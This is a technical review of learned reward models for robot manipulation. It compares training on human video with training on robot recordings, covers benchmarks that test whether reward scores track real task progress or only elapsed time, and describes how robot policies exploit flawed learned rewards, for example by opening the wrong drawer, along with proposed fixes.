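| GVL | Examples in the prompt | No training; the example shows how to score the task |
| RoboReward | None | – |
| Robometer | 37,030 kitchen clips, plus the human part of 35,902 paired recordings | For the kitchen clips, which of two videos better fits the instruction |
| VLAC | Over 3,000 hours of Ego4D | How much progress one frame makes over another |
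| Robo-Dopamine | Part of a 3,400-hour mixture | How much progress one frame makes over another, with stages marked by people |

VLAC (Vision-Language-Action-Critic) relies on human video much more heavily. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained it on more than 3,000 hours of human video and about 1,200 hours of robot data. They sampled the robot data more often, so the human video dataset Ego4D supplied only 14.6% of the training mixture. The model can produce robot actions as well as rewards, but it learned nothing about actions from the human video.

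To score progress, VLAC compares two frames. The label for going from frame i to a frame Δt later in a video of T frames is

c = Δt / (T − i)

or the share of the remaining task that the robot or person completes in between. Going from frame 20 to frame 60 of a 100-frame video gives 40/80 = 0.5. For reversed pairs, the formula as printed can give very large negative numbers, such as −3 for going from frame 80 back to frame 20. VLAC's scores stay between −1 and 1, so the training program presumably handles these pairs differently.

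Zhai and colleagues also set the label to zero when the two images differ by less than 1%, which removes false progress labels when nothing is happening. This should work well for a fixed robot camera, but it probably misses most pauses in Ego4D because the head-mounted camera keeps moving.

### Training VLAC without Ego4D

Zhai and colleagues trained VLAC with and without Ego4D, so comparing the two versions shows what the human video adds. They tested both on successful and failed videos, playing each one forwards and backwards. A model that scores everything as progress would get a high VOC on successful videos played forwards and a low one on the same videos played backwards, where progress scores should fall. Higher numbers are better in every row except the last, and all results are from tests without an example video.

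| Test videos | Forwards, without human video | Forwards, with | Reversed, without human video | Reversed, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID, a robot dataset used in training | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| RT-1, new robot | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Dobb-E, new gripper and viewpoint | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| RH20T, new robots | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| EgoDex, human hands | 0.58 | 0.05 | −0.41 | 0.48 |
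| RoboFAC, successful attempts | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| RoboFAC, failed attempts | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.16 | −0.06 |

The benefit is clearest on RoboFAC, a dataset of robot successes and failures. Human video widened the gap between the forward scores for successful and failed attempts from 0.25 to 0.46. Zhai and colleagues take this as a sign that human video helps the model understand robot tasks.

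But human video lowered the forward scores on RT-1, Dobb-E and RH20T, and it also lowered the reversed score on RT-1. If human video simply improved the model's understanding of tasks, we would expect these datasets to benefit most, because their robots were new to the model.

Results on EgoDex's videos of human hands may help explain the pattern. Without Ego4D in its training data, VLAC tended to score these videos as progress even when they were reversed. With Ego4D, it became much better at recognising reversed videos but could hardly order the frames of normal ones. Human video seems to have made VLAC less likely to score any movement as progress, which would make its scores more accurate for failed attempts but less accurate for some successful ones.

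When the model also received an example video, which can show a person or a robot, both versions improved on most datasets. The VOC on RT-1 was then 0.96 for the version without human video and 0.91 for the version with it, so most of the difference disappeared.

Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The comparison also covers only how well the versions score videos. In the real-robot tests, practice with VLAC's reward raised success on four tasks from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts, but no robot practised with the version that lacked human video.

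### Human video with the stages marked

In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) prepared their videos more carefully. Their training set has over 100,000 recordings of real robots, simulated robots and people filmed from a first-person viewpoint, covering more than 350 everyday tasks. Annotators marked where one stage of a task ends and the next begins. Each stage then counts for the same amount of progress, however long it took. If closing a drawer consists of reaching, gripping and pushing, each stage is worth a third of the task, even if there is a long pause before gripping.

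Robo-Dopamine also predicts relative progress between two moments, but it divides a forward change by the distance left to the goal and a backward change by the distance already covered. Going from 20% to 60% complete gives 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and going from 80% back to 20% gives −0.6/0.8 = −0.75. The result always lies between −1 and 1, which avoids the problem in VLAC's printed formula.

The model learned from all three kinds of recording together, so its overall accuracy doesn't show what the human video contributed. In its main robot tests, it also trained further on a demonstration of each new task. One policy then went from almost no successes to 95% after about 150 attempts, or an hour of practice. This impressive result shows how quickly the reward adapts to a task, but it doesn't measure how well the model can score a task that nobody has demonstrated.

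### Has broad pretraining made human video unnecessary?

The best argument against dedicated human-video rewards is that RoboReward does well without any. Liang and colleagues tested it alongside the other models on their new robot recordings:

| Reward model | VOC | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| VLAC, 8 billion parameters | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| GVL with GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| ReWiND, trained on Robometer's data | 0.51 | 0.01 |
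| Robo-Dopamine, without a goal image | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

VLAC trained on thousands of hours of human video and came last on VOC, so having a lot of human video isn't enough for a good score on this test. Human video isn't necessary either, since Robometer beat every other model even when it trained on the same data as RoboReward.

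ReWiND's result suggests that the VLM matters a great deal. ReWiND was trained on the same million recordings as Robometer, but it used a much smaller network on top of fixed image features and couldn't rank attempts at all. The two models differ in both size and pretraining, so the test can't separate those effects. Pretraining alone doesn't guarantee a good reward. GPT-5 mini graded finished attempts almost as accurately as RoboReward, but it did badly in this test, where it had to score individual frames.

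The table is weaker evidence about human video in general. The models differ in their starting VLM, their labels and their failed examples, any of which could explain why VLAC did badly. Robo-Dopamine also ran without the goal image it normally uses. And if the VLMs learned about household tasks partly from videos of people, human video may have contributed to RoboReward's success, even though RoboReward didn't need extra human video.

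The reason to add more human video is to cover tasks that robot datasets lack, such as threading a needle or changing a bicycle tyre, where it should be most useful. Most of the tests above involve towels, spoons, bowls and drawers, which robots already handle in many datasets. A benchmark of such tabletop tasks would not measure this benefit.

For common tabletop tasks, the evidence favours robot recordings with plenty of real and synthetic failures, and human video seems optional. Whether human video helps with rarer tasks is still unknown. A direct test would be to choose tasks that appear in the human video but not in the robot training data, train the same model with and without that video, and have a robot practise the tasks with each version. VLAC's ablation comes closest, but it compares datasets instead of tasks and doesn't test whether a robot learns better.

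## Do learned rewards track the task or only the passage of time?

A program that ignores the video and returns the fraction of time elapsed gets a perfect value-order correlation (VOC). Its output rises steadily from 0 to 1, so it always ranks the frames in chronological order. Researchers usually compute VOC on successful videos, in which progress also increases with time, so a high VOC doesn't show whether a model has learned to track progress or time.

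Suppose a robot shuts a drawer in ten seconds, then catches the handle with its gripper and pulls the drawer open again over the next five. A reward that tracks only elapsed time gives the last frame a score of 1, although the drawer is as open as it was at the start. Only videos like this can be used to distinguish such a reward from one that tracks the drawer, and successful demonstrations contain very few such reversals.

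In November 2026, Liang and colleagues at the National University of Singapore (not the Liang and colleagues who built Robometer) released RRM-Bench-1K, a test that consists largely of such cases. On this test, the clock's VOC is 1.000, higher than that of any of the 27 evaluators they compared.

### Labels that can go down

RRM-Bench-1K contains 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. It covers five types of robot, three with one arm and two with two arms. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures were not staged. Up to three cameras filmed each attempt, and the videos from each camera are counted separately, as are copies with a narrower instruction. There are therefore far fewer separate attempts than videos, apparently fewer than 220.

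To label the videos, annotators split each task's instruction into units, such as getting one object to its destination, and decided whether each unit could lose its credit after being completed. A placement that has to last loses its credit if the robot undoes it, but an action that only has to happen once keeps its credit. The annotators then marked when something was completed, failed or came undone, checking suggestions from AI models against the video. A program turned these events into a task-state score between 0 and 1 for every moment.

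In one video, a robot putting books back on a shelf knocks the shelf over after 19.6 seconds. The task-state score drops to 0, while a running tally of completed actions, which the researchers kept for comparison, ends at 0.25. The two scores ended differently in 73 attempts, more than a third of the total.

### Four contrasts

The benchmark includes four sets of videos in which a familiar sign of success is misleading or missing:

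| What goes wrong | Example | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot makes a watering motion but doesn't water the plant | Stay below the score for a watered plant |
| Wrong object or place | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | Stay below the score for the right basket |
| Achievement later lost | The robot shelves a book, then knocks over the shelf | Fall when the shelf falls |
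| Decisive view hidden | The robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer, but the wrist camera shows only the drawer's front | Signal that the view isn't enough |

Liang and colleagues plotted the scores from nine evaluators for each of these examples. After the failed watering, six of the nine scores stayed level or rose. In the basket video, the score from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rose to full progress, and only one evaluator's score ended near zero. When the shelf fell, five scores dropped to 0.05 or below, but two ended higher than before.

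The robot put the bottle opener in the drawer. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the attempt a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera. The low score is understandable because the wrist camera never showed the placement, but using it as a reward would penalize a successful attempt.

### Counting the falls

For the main test, the researchers sampled the videos once a second and kept the 17,381 steps at which the task state changed. They checked whether each evaluator's score moved in the same direction as the task-state score, which fell in 1,702 of those steps, about one in ten.

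Precision is the share of an evaluator's predicted falls that were real, and recall is the share of real falls that it predicted. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward has a precision of 0.209 and a recall of 0.044, so about four in five of its predicted falls were false alarms and it missed more than 95% of the real ones. Its F1 is 0.072. A clock gets 0 because it never predicts a fall. A program that predicted a fall at every step would get about 0.18, with perfect recall and a precision of about 0.1.

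The 27 evaluators were 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose VLMs and a model that returns probabilities for fixed answers. Two specialised models in the table are newer than those described so far. Flora-Rewarder grades the outcome of an attempt, and VLAC-Cut comes from the same line of work as VLAC but was trained on robot videos with failures and recoveries marked. The ranking column gives Kendall's tau, as in Robometer's tests. All figures are for a single camera, and the two general-purpose models in the table received each video's frames in order.

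| Evaluator | VOC | Ranking of attempts | Precision on falls | Recall on falls | F1 on falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 |
| VLAC-8B | 0.414 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.285 | 0.169 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, 4B preview | 0.598 | 0.311 | 0.158 | 0.518 | 0.242 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.172 | 0.472 | 0.252 |
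| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.697 | 0.237 | 0.354 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |

RoboReward has one of the highest VOCs among the specialised models and the lowest F1. It was built to grade finished attempts, so it is at a disadvantage on this test. Its score stayed the same on 73% of the steps, and an unchanged score counts as a miss.

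OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest F1, 0.366. When it predicted a fall in task progress, it was usually right, but it missed about three quarters of the falls. Most specialised models instead predicted far too many. The median specialised model predicted a fall on a quarter of the steps where the task was advancing. A robot rewarded for changes in that model's score would lose reward on those steps.

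The results also depended on which frames the researchers gave the models and in what order. With only two neighbouring frames at a time, GPT-6.1 Sol detected more falls (recall 0.355) but raised many more false alarms (precision 0.326). Gemini 3.8 Flash had an F1 of 0.329 with pairs of frames, 0.305 with whole videos in order, and 0.240 with Generative Value Learning's shuffled frames.

### Are the falls real?

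The low F1 values probably understate the models' performance somewhat. Half of the falls (863) mark the end of a failed attempt at part of the task. The labelling program provisionally raises the score during an attempt and lowers it again if the robot fails. A model that never raised its score has no increase to reverse, but the test counts its unchanged score as a miss.

Separating the results by cause avoids some of this difficulty. Another 704 falls follow a drop or a failed release, and the general-purpose models caught 12% to 39% of them when given whole videos. They caught at most 6% of the 54 falls that follow a placement in the wrong spot. Specialised models did better on wrong placements, but none caught more than half. Liang and colleagues suggest that a drop looks like a setback, but a wrong placement looks like progress to any model that doesn't check the destination against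 the instruction.

Robometer detected 55% of the setbacks in which the robot lost something it had achieved, the larger preview of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 detected 68%, and RoboReward detected none. However, there were only 66 such setbacks, from seven attempts, so a single attempt could change these percentages a lot.

The researchers also tested whether each evaluator's scores followed elapsed time or the task state more closely, using the 131 attempts in which the task state fell at some point or the robot didn't finish. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the scores followed elapsed time more closely in most of these attempts. Robometer's did so in 75% of them and GPT-6.1 Sol's in 39%. But the typical gap between the scores' correlation with elapsed time and their correlation with the task state was at most 0.05 for every evaluator, so most evaluators tracked time only slightly more closely than the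 task.

### Picking the best attempt

The same models are much better at judging whole attempts. In 28 tasks where some attempts got further than others, the researchers checked whether each model gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt. GPT-6.1 Sol did so 85% of the time and Flora-Rewarder 75%, compared with 44% for a random choice. TOPReward, which uses the probability a VLM assigns to the answer that the task is done, did so only 38% of the time.

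Filtering worked well too. Of the tenth of attempts with the highest final scores, all were complete successes when Robometer did the scoring, 93% with RoboReward, and 87% with GPT-6.1 Sol. In a random selection, 47% would have been. RoboReward could therefore be good for choosing which recordings a robot should learn from, even though its scores hardly change when something goes wrong during an attempt.

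Choosing recordings requires only that good attempts end with higher scores than bad ones, by any margin. Errors in earlier scores don't affect the choice. A robot that receives a reward at every step depends on all the intermediate scores, so a model's success at ranking recordings is weak evidence that it can guide the robot's practice.

A model can also be good at detecting falls but bad at judging endings. VLAC-Cut had the best F1 on falls among the specialised models with one camera, but it scored half of the failed attempts in the first two contrast sets as highly as a typical success. The share was 72% for VLAC-8B, 9% for Robometer and 3% for Flora-Rewarder. The comparison included 34 failed attempts, so 3% is one attempt.

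### When the camera can't see

Of the 26 evaluators that could take part in this test, 24 got worse at predicting the direction of change when the decisive view was hidden, which is unsurprising given the missing information. The more serious problem is that none of them could signal that the view was insufficient.

In 22 videos, nothing relevant to the task was visible. When the general-purpose models compared two frames at a time, six of the seven still reported progress on 55% to 99% of the steps. This is partly because the prompt told them to choose between progress and regress even if the evidence was ambiguous. With whole videos, their scores hardly changed, which seems sensible when nothing relevant is visible. The benchmark therefore leaves open whether these models could recognise a useless view if the prompt allowed that answer, but it does show that the reward models, as people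 currently run them, return a number even when the view is useless.

More cameras help some models. On 205 clips filmed by three cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 on falls rose from 0.348 to 0.514 when it compared pairs of moments using all three views. That is well above the best result in the main test, but it comes from fewer clips. The 4-billion-parameter preview of Robo-Dopamine 2.0, which is designed for three views, improved from 0.242 to 0.316 on nearly all the videos. Its answers also depended on which camera the researchers treated as the main one.

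### Running the video backwards

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested many of the same models on different videos. Its benchmark has 2,792 test recordings of 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 15 simulated and 20 real. People steered the robots so that the researchers could film matching versions of the same error. In one version the robot carries on, in another it fixes the mistake, and in a third it tries to fix it and fails.

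They also changed VOC to detect scores that only track elapsed time. Their version, Cycle-VOC, plays a successful video forwards and then backwards as one continuous recording. The score should rise in the first half and fall in the second, and Cycle-VOC averages the score's correlations with those two expected orders. A score that only tracks elapsed time rises throughout, so its correlations are 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, which average to 0.

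Memory-VOC is ordinary VOC measured on long tasks in which the same view recurs, for example because the robot repeats an action. To judge progress from the video, a model needs to keep track of what the robot has already done. A model that only tracks elapsed time also gets a perfect score, so Memory-VOC is informative only alongside Cycle-VOC.

| Evaluator | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Memory-VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
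| Clock | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| TOPReward, 32B | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| LIV | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

TOPReward comes closest to tracking only elapsed time. Robometer clearly tracks more than time, but it misjudges progress when the same view recurs. GPT-6.1 Sol does well on all three measures, perhaps helped by a prompt that told it to keep credit for completed work unless the robot undid it.

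Robometer scores 0.89 on Cycle-VOC, which uses reversed video, but its F1 on real falls is only 0.214. The most likely explanation is that it trained on rewound videos, which look just like the second half of the test, whereas video of a robot really dropping something still runs forwards. Cycle-VOC is a good way to detect models that only track the passage of time, but a high score doesn't show that a model will notice when a robot drops something.

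The recordings of recoveries are closer to what happens when a robot practises. GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose after 89% of successful corrections. It should have fallen after failed ones, but did so in only 48% of cases. Several other models had the same weakness, including Flora-Rewarder and the newer versions of Robo-Dopamine. These models seem to detect an attempted correction more readily than whether it worked.

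### Changing the words

Liu and colleagues also kept the video the same and changed the instruction. When the wrong instructions came from other tasks, Robometer's score rose most with the true instruction in 82% of the videos. When the wrong instructions differed from the true one only in an object, action, placement or constraint, Robometer fell to 29%, and Flora-Rewarder did best at 70%. This fits the wrong-basket results from RRM-Bench-1K, which used different videos and a different method.

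The reward should also stay the same when an instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 checked paraphrases of their instructions. Rewording alone could change a VLM's verdict on the same video from failure to success. Larger models and explicit reasoning didn't reliably fix this, but reward models trained on robot recordings were much more stable. On RRM-Bench-1K, by contrast, general-purpose models often beat the specialised ones. Someone who chose GPT-6.1 Sol because it can detect falls would still need to check that its scores don't depend on phrasing.

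Other test sets cover narrower questions. Liang and colleagues give their sizes:

| Test set | What it tests | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal-Value-Bench | Scores when a robot hesitates or retries | 800 recordings, 15 tasks |
| FailBench | Whether an attempt succeeded | 2,197 attempts from 14 sources |
| RoboPulse | Which of two moments is further along | 1,800 pairs, 816 tasks |
| RoboPulse++ | Whether an interval brought progress or a setback | 2,244 intervals |
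| ManiRewardBench | Progress by stage, and success | 653 attempts, 130 tasks |
| Progress-Bench | Progress relative to a demonstration, including unanswerable cases | over 3,000 examples |
| OpenGVL | The order of shuffled frames | 200 recordings from four datasets |

None of them measures how well a robot learns from the reward. Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward can improve a policy without representing progress accurately, and that an accurate progress model can still be unsuitable for controlling a robot.

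### Where this leaves rewards from human video

Most of the models in these tests learned mainly from robot recordings. The 27 evaluators in RRM-Bench-1K did not include Value-Implicit Pre-training or the Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator, two of the main attempts to learn a general reward from human video. VLAC did poorly on that benchmark, but as in Robometer's comparison, it differs from the other models in too many ways for the result to be strong evidence about human video.

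LIV's result in RoboValue is the closest thing to a direct test, because LIV learned from no robot data. Its VOC was 0.08, and it gave the successful attempt a higher final score than the failed one in 54% of pairs, compared with 52% for random scores. But RoboValue gave it only sentences as goals, and LIV had done far better with goal images in Generative Value Learning's tests.

LIV's VOC and Cycle-VOC are identical because LIV scores one image at a time, so a frame gets the same score whichever direction the video plays. Value-Implicit Pre-training also compares a single image with a goal, so its score can't depend on the length of the video either. Neither can track elapsed time the way TOPReward seems to.

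Such a reward can still follow the position of the arm, as it did when Verghese and Atkeson's robot moved its empty gripper across the cloth. This case resembles the benchmark's examples of motion without effect. These rewards should also work poorly when the same view recurs, because they have no record of earlier frames.

The missing models wouldn't be difficult to include. Value-Implicit Pre-training could use the last frame of a successful attempt from the same camera as its goal image. The Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator could use a video of a person doing the task as its goal, and the ranking tests would suit it best because it scores a stretch of video. Both models learned from footage in which people rarely put things in the wrong basket or knock over the shelf they have just filled, so they probably wouldn't handle those cases well.

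## What happens when a robot optimises a learned reward?

A benchmark has a fixed set of videos, so a reward model's mistakes only lower its average result. A robot that practises makes its own videos and does more of whatever scored well. If the model gives high scores to some kind of failure, the robot may stumble on that failure and learn to repeat it. Researchers call it reward hacking when the learned score rises although the robot isn't doing the task.

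Rewards learned from human video are especially vulnerable to this because the footage contains few failures. The network has to extrapolate to score a robot that misses the handle or presses on the cabinet beside the drawer. Some of these scores will be too low, which slows learning. Others will be too high, and optimisation will steer the robot towards the behaviour that earns them.

### From filtering to practice

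Suppose one behaviour in a thousand gets a falsely high score. Someone who filters 100 recordings has about a 10% chance of finding one. A planner that tries 32 sequences at each of 50 steps has an 80% chance, and it carries out the highest-scoring sequence it finds. A robot that practises for 5,000 attempts will probably find about five, and each one makes the next more likely.

| Use of the reward | What the reward has to get right | Where a false high score can come from |
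|---|---|---|
| Filtering recordings | Which attempts ended better | The recordings |
| Choosing among a policy's suggested actions | Which of a few outcomes is best | Things the policy already tends to do |
| Weighting demonstrations | How much better one step is than another | The recordings, but the policy learns the mistake |
| Planning | Which of many predicted outcomes is best | Anything the planner can propose, and errors in the predictions |
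| Online reinforcement learning | The score of every state the robot reaches | Anything the robot can do, with thousands of tries |

The order is rough, but Liang and colleagues, who made RRM-Bench-1K, reach the same general conclusion, that the more strongly a use optimises the reward, the more accurate the reward has to be. Earlier results fit this. Value-Implicit Pre-training helped a real arm when it only reweighted demonstrations, but made the arm worse when the arm practised. Some of the rewards it was compared with had already done worse when a planner searched harder.

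### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer opened by at least 54 millimetres. A failed attempt was a "wrong-object failure" if the robot pulled the upper drawer out by more than another 20 millimetres. The simulator measured both distances, while the reward model received only images.

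The robot started with a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into movements over several steps. It succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusted all 252 million of the policy's parameters over 40 rounds of 126 attempts. In the main test, the reward was the probability that the task was done, which Robometer estimated from eight frames. Other runs used different rewards, including the simulator's measure of completion. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points, averaged over three to five runs per reward.

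| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Training with Robometer raised the robot's success rate but also taught the robot to open the wrong drawer, which the success rate alone doesn't reveal. This wasn't an unavoidable side effect of practice, since training with the completion signal raised success at least as much and left wrong-object failures about the same.

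The policies behaved similarly on a real arm, without further training. In 120 attempts per reward, the arm opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the completion signal, compared with 8.3% before training. The effect was smaller but still clear when Luo and colleagues started from a different policy and drawer layout.

Robometer's published recipe also ends an attempt once the model's estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, the estimate passed this threshold in 89% of the wrong-object failures but only 73% of the successes.

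### Why the usual checks missed it

Before using a reward model, people usually check that it separates successes from failures. Robometer passed this check. Take a random success and a random failure from the starting policy's attempts, and Robometer gave the success the higher score 85% of the time. For wrong-object failures alone, the figure was 54%, hardly better than a coin toss. The overall figure hides this because it is a weighted average:

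A(all failures) = λ · A(wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) · A(other failures)

Here λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, about 17%. The other failures mostly achieved nothing, so they were easy to score correctly. With a value of 0.91 for those failures, the weighted sum is 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 = 0.85.

A short piece of theory explains why success rose as well. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy π₀, which discourages large changes. The best policy then changes the probability of each possible attempt τ according to its reward r(τ):

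π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · e^(r(τ)/β)

When β is large, a kind of attempt becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts, even if it scores lower than a success. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.18.

If every attempt received the average score of its kind and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%, while the remaining failures would fall from 69% to 47%. The actual training runs ended with about 27% successes and 25% wrong-object failures.

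Harder optimisation can turn the gain in success into a loss. If the very highest scores go to wrong-object failures, the policy eventually replaces successes with them. Luo and colleagues saw this in a more restricted set-up, where the robot could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of noise. Wrong-object failures became more common in 11 of 20 runs with Robometer or LIV, including some with each reward. LIV was trained on human video, so rewards trained that way can have this problem too.

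### Predicting and preventing the error

The theory suggests a test that researchers can run before training. They have the starting policy make a few hundred attempts, label them, and compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts those failures could replace. Luo and colleagues applied this test to nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward. All nine predictions were correct, and they made seven of them before training.

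In the most striking case, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a block and leave a slightly different red cube alone. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so a wrong stack always replaced a right one. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from one position, whichever cube was there. When the wrong cube was in that position, training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When the cubes swapped places, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose above 80%.

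The fix in the last row of the drawer table also follows from the theory. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object not mentioned in the instruction to its starting position, renders the images again and passes them to Robometer. Opening the upper drawer then receives little reward, because that drawer looks untouched in the new images. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer 10.8% of the time. A cruder rule, which gave no reward whenever an unmentioned object moved, failed because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

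Re-rendering needs no labels, but it needs a simulator in which a program can move objects, so a robot practising in a real kitchen can't use it. It also can't help with mistakes made with the right object, such as spilling a cup's contents. The test before training works for real robots if a person labels 120 to 512 videos, fewer than the 5,040 attempts in one training run. The test only covers failures that the starting policy already makes, though, and practice can produce new ones.

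### Scores that people disagree with

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that reward models give scores that are too high because they were trained on too little bad behaviour. They tested ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and Generative Value Learning (GVL) with GPT-5 on robot attempts that people had scored for RoboArena. They measured how often each model put two attempts at a task in the same order as the person who scored them.

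On pick-and-place tasks, the models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs. On tool-use tasks, they agreed on 52% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Tian and colleagues ranked the attempts by adding up each attempt's frame scores, which could favour longer videos and may explain some of the disagreement.

In one of their examples, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, yet all three models gave high scores. In another, a robot poured some of the nuts beside the plate, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. Both robots made the movements of the task, which is roughly what a reward based on the order of frames learns to recognise.

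Tian and colleagues then put examples of failure into GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of common failures hardly helped. Adding robot videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. For pouring and tool use, the model also needed a score for each moment of the failed video, and adding these scores improved accuracy by about 10%. They got the scores by asking the model ten times and keeping a set of answers that agreed with the human preference.

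These experiments only partly support the argument. The failure examples came from the same tasks as the test videos, so the results don't show that failure examples from one task help with another. Also, no robot was trained using the improved scores.

Tian and colleagues also answer several objections. To the objection that vision-language models have already seen plenty of accidents online, they reply that these models still over-reward robots, presumably because footage of accidents doesn't come with a person's judgement of a robot's behaviour. Another objection is that a model could report when it is uncertain. They reply, rightly it seems, that with only videos of successes, nobody can measure how often a model gives a high score to a failure. They take more seriously the idea of writing success conditions as formal rules, and suggest combining such rules with learned rewards.

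Collecting bad behaviour on purpose is slow and can damage the robot. The easiest part of the proposal is for laboratories and companies to stop throwing away the failures they already record.

### Pushing the scores back

PROGRESSOR takes a different approach. It assumes that anything the robot does while practising is worse than it looks. Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROGRESSOR*, train a network on three frames of a successful video: a starting frame i, a goal frame g and a frame j between them. The target is the share of the time that has passed:

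progress = (j − i) / (g − i)

For frame 30 of a stretch from frame 10 to frame 50, that is 0.5. The network predicts a normal distribution with mean μ, and the reward is

r = μ − 0.4 · H

where H is the distribution's entropy, which is larger when the network is less certain.

While the robot practises, the network keeps training on the successful videos with the usual targets. It also trains on the robot's own frames, with a target of 90% of its current prediction (0.9μ). Ayalew and colleagues call this push-back. If the network fits each new target exactly, a score of 0.8 drops to 0.72, then to 0.65, and reaches 0.28 after ten updates.

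An image that turns up in both kinds of video gets two competing targets. Suppose its correct progress is p, and a share w of its training examples comes from the robot. The prediction settles where

μ = (1 − w)p + 0.9wμ, which gives μ = p(1 − w) / (1 − 0.9w)

If half the examples come from the robot, the score is 0.91p, so the robot loses little by doing what the expert did. If nine in ten do, the score is 0.53p. An image that only the robot ever produces sinks to zero. This is useful if the robot is pressing on the cabinet, but it would be just as true if the robot had found a good new way to shut the drawer. (A real network gives similar images similar scores, so it won't follow the formula exactly.)

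Ayalew and colleagues trained simulated robots on six Meta-World tasks without any success signal. They had learned the reward from 100 simulated expert videos per task. On drawer opening and hammering, the robots earned more of the simulator's own reward than with any competing method after only a tenth of the training time. Push-back helped most with hammering and door opening.

The exception was the point-reaching task. The robot did very well after a tenth of the training but then got worse, and it declined more with push-back than without it. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that push-back was penalising behaviour that was already close to the expert's, and they suggest varying its strength during training. Weakening it once the robot starts to succeed would make sense, but that requires a reliable way to detect success, which the learned reward was largely meant to provide.

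None of these simulated robots used a reward learned from human video. To test one, Ayalew and colleagues trained a separate version of PROGRESSOR on about 1.29 million frames from EPIC-KITCHENS, froze it, and used it to weight demonstrations on a real arm. Each of four tasks had 40 demonstrations, half of them failures. In a later version of the paper, they retrained Value-Implicit Pre-training and R3M on the same kitchen footage, and PROGRESSOR still did better than either on average. GVL did about as well as PROGRESSOR at closing a drawer and placing a cup, but much worse at opening a drawer and pushing a block.

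That is good evidence for the human-video reward in a use that puts little optimisation pressure on it. But the real-robot tests did not use push-back, so the work does not show that push-back can keep a reward from human video accurate while a robot practises. A later system, *ProgAgent* (2026), also uses push-back against false high scores.

### Explaining before scoring

A reward model might also make fewer mistakes if it first has to describe what happened. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that receives the instruction, the first frame, the most recent frames and its previous progress estimate. The model writes a short explanation of what has changed and what remains to be done, then gives a progress score between −100 and 100.

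The model is the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, further trained on 1.2 million such explanations, made from 41,000 real and simulated robot videos, and on more general material about space and time. The score is only a tiny part of each answer, so a second stage of training rewarded the model for getting the score right.

Schroeder and colleagues then tested the most demanding use of a reward, in which robots start with random movements and learn from the model's scores alone, without demonstrations or a success signal. Across 40 tasks, six of them on a real arm, the robots succeeded at least half the time on 24. They reached that rate on seven tasks with GPT-5 as the reward and on five with Gemini. Robots trained with the specialised reward models, including Robometer, made almost no progress outside Meta-World.

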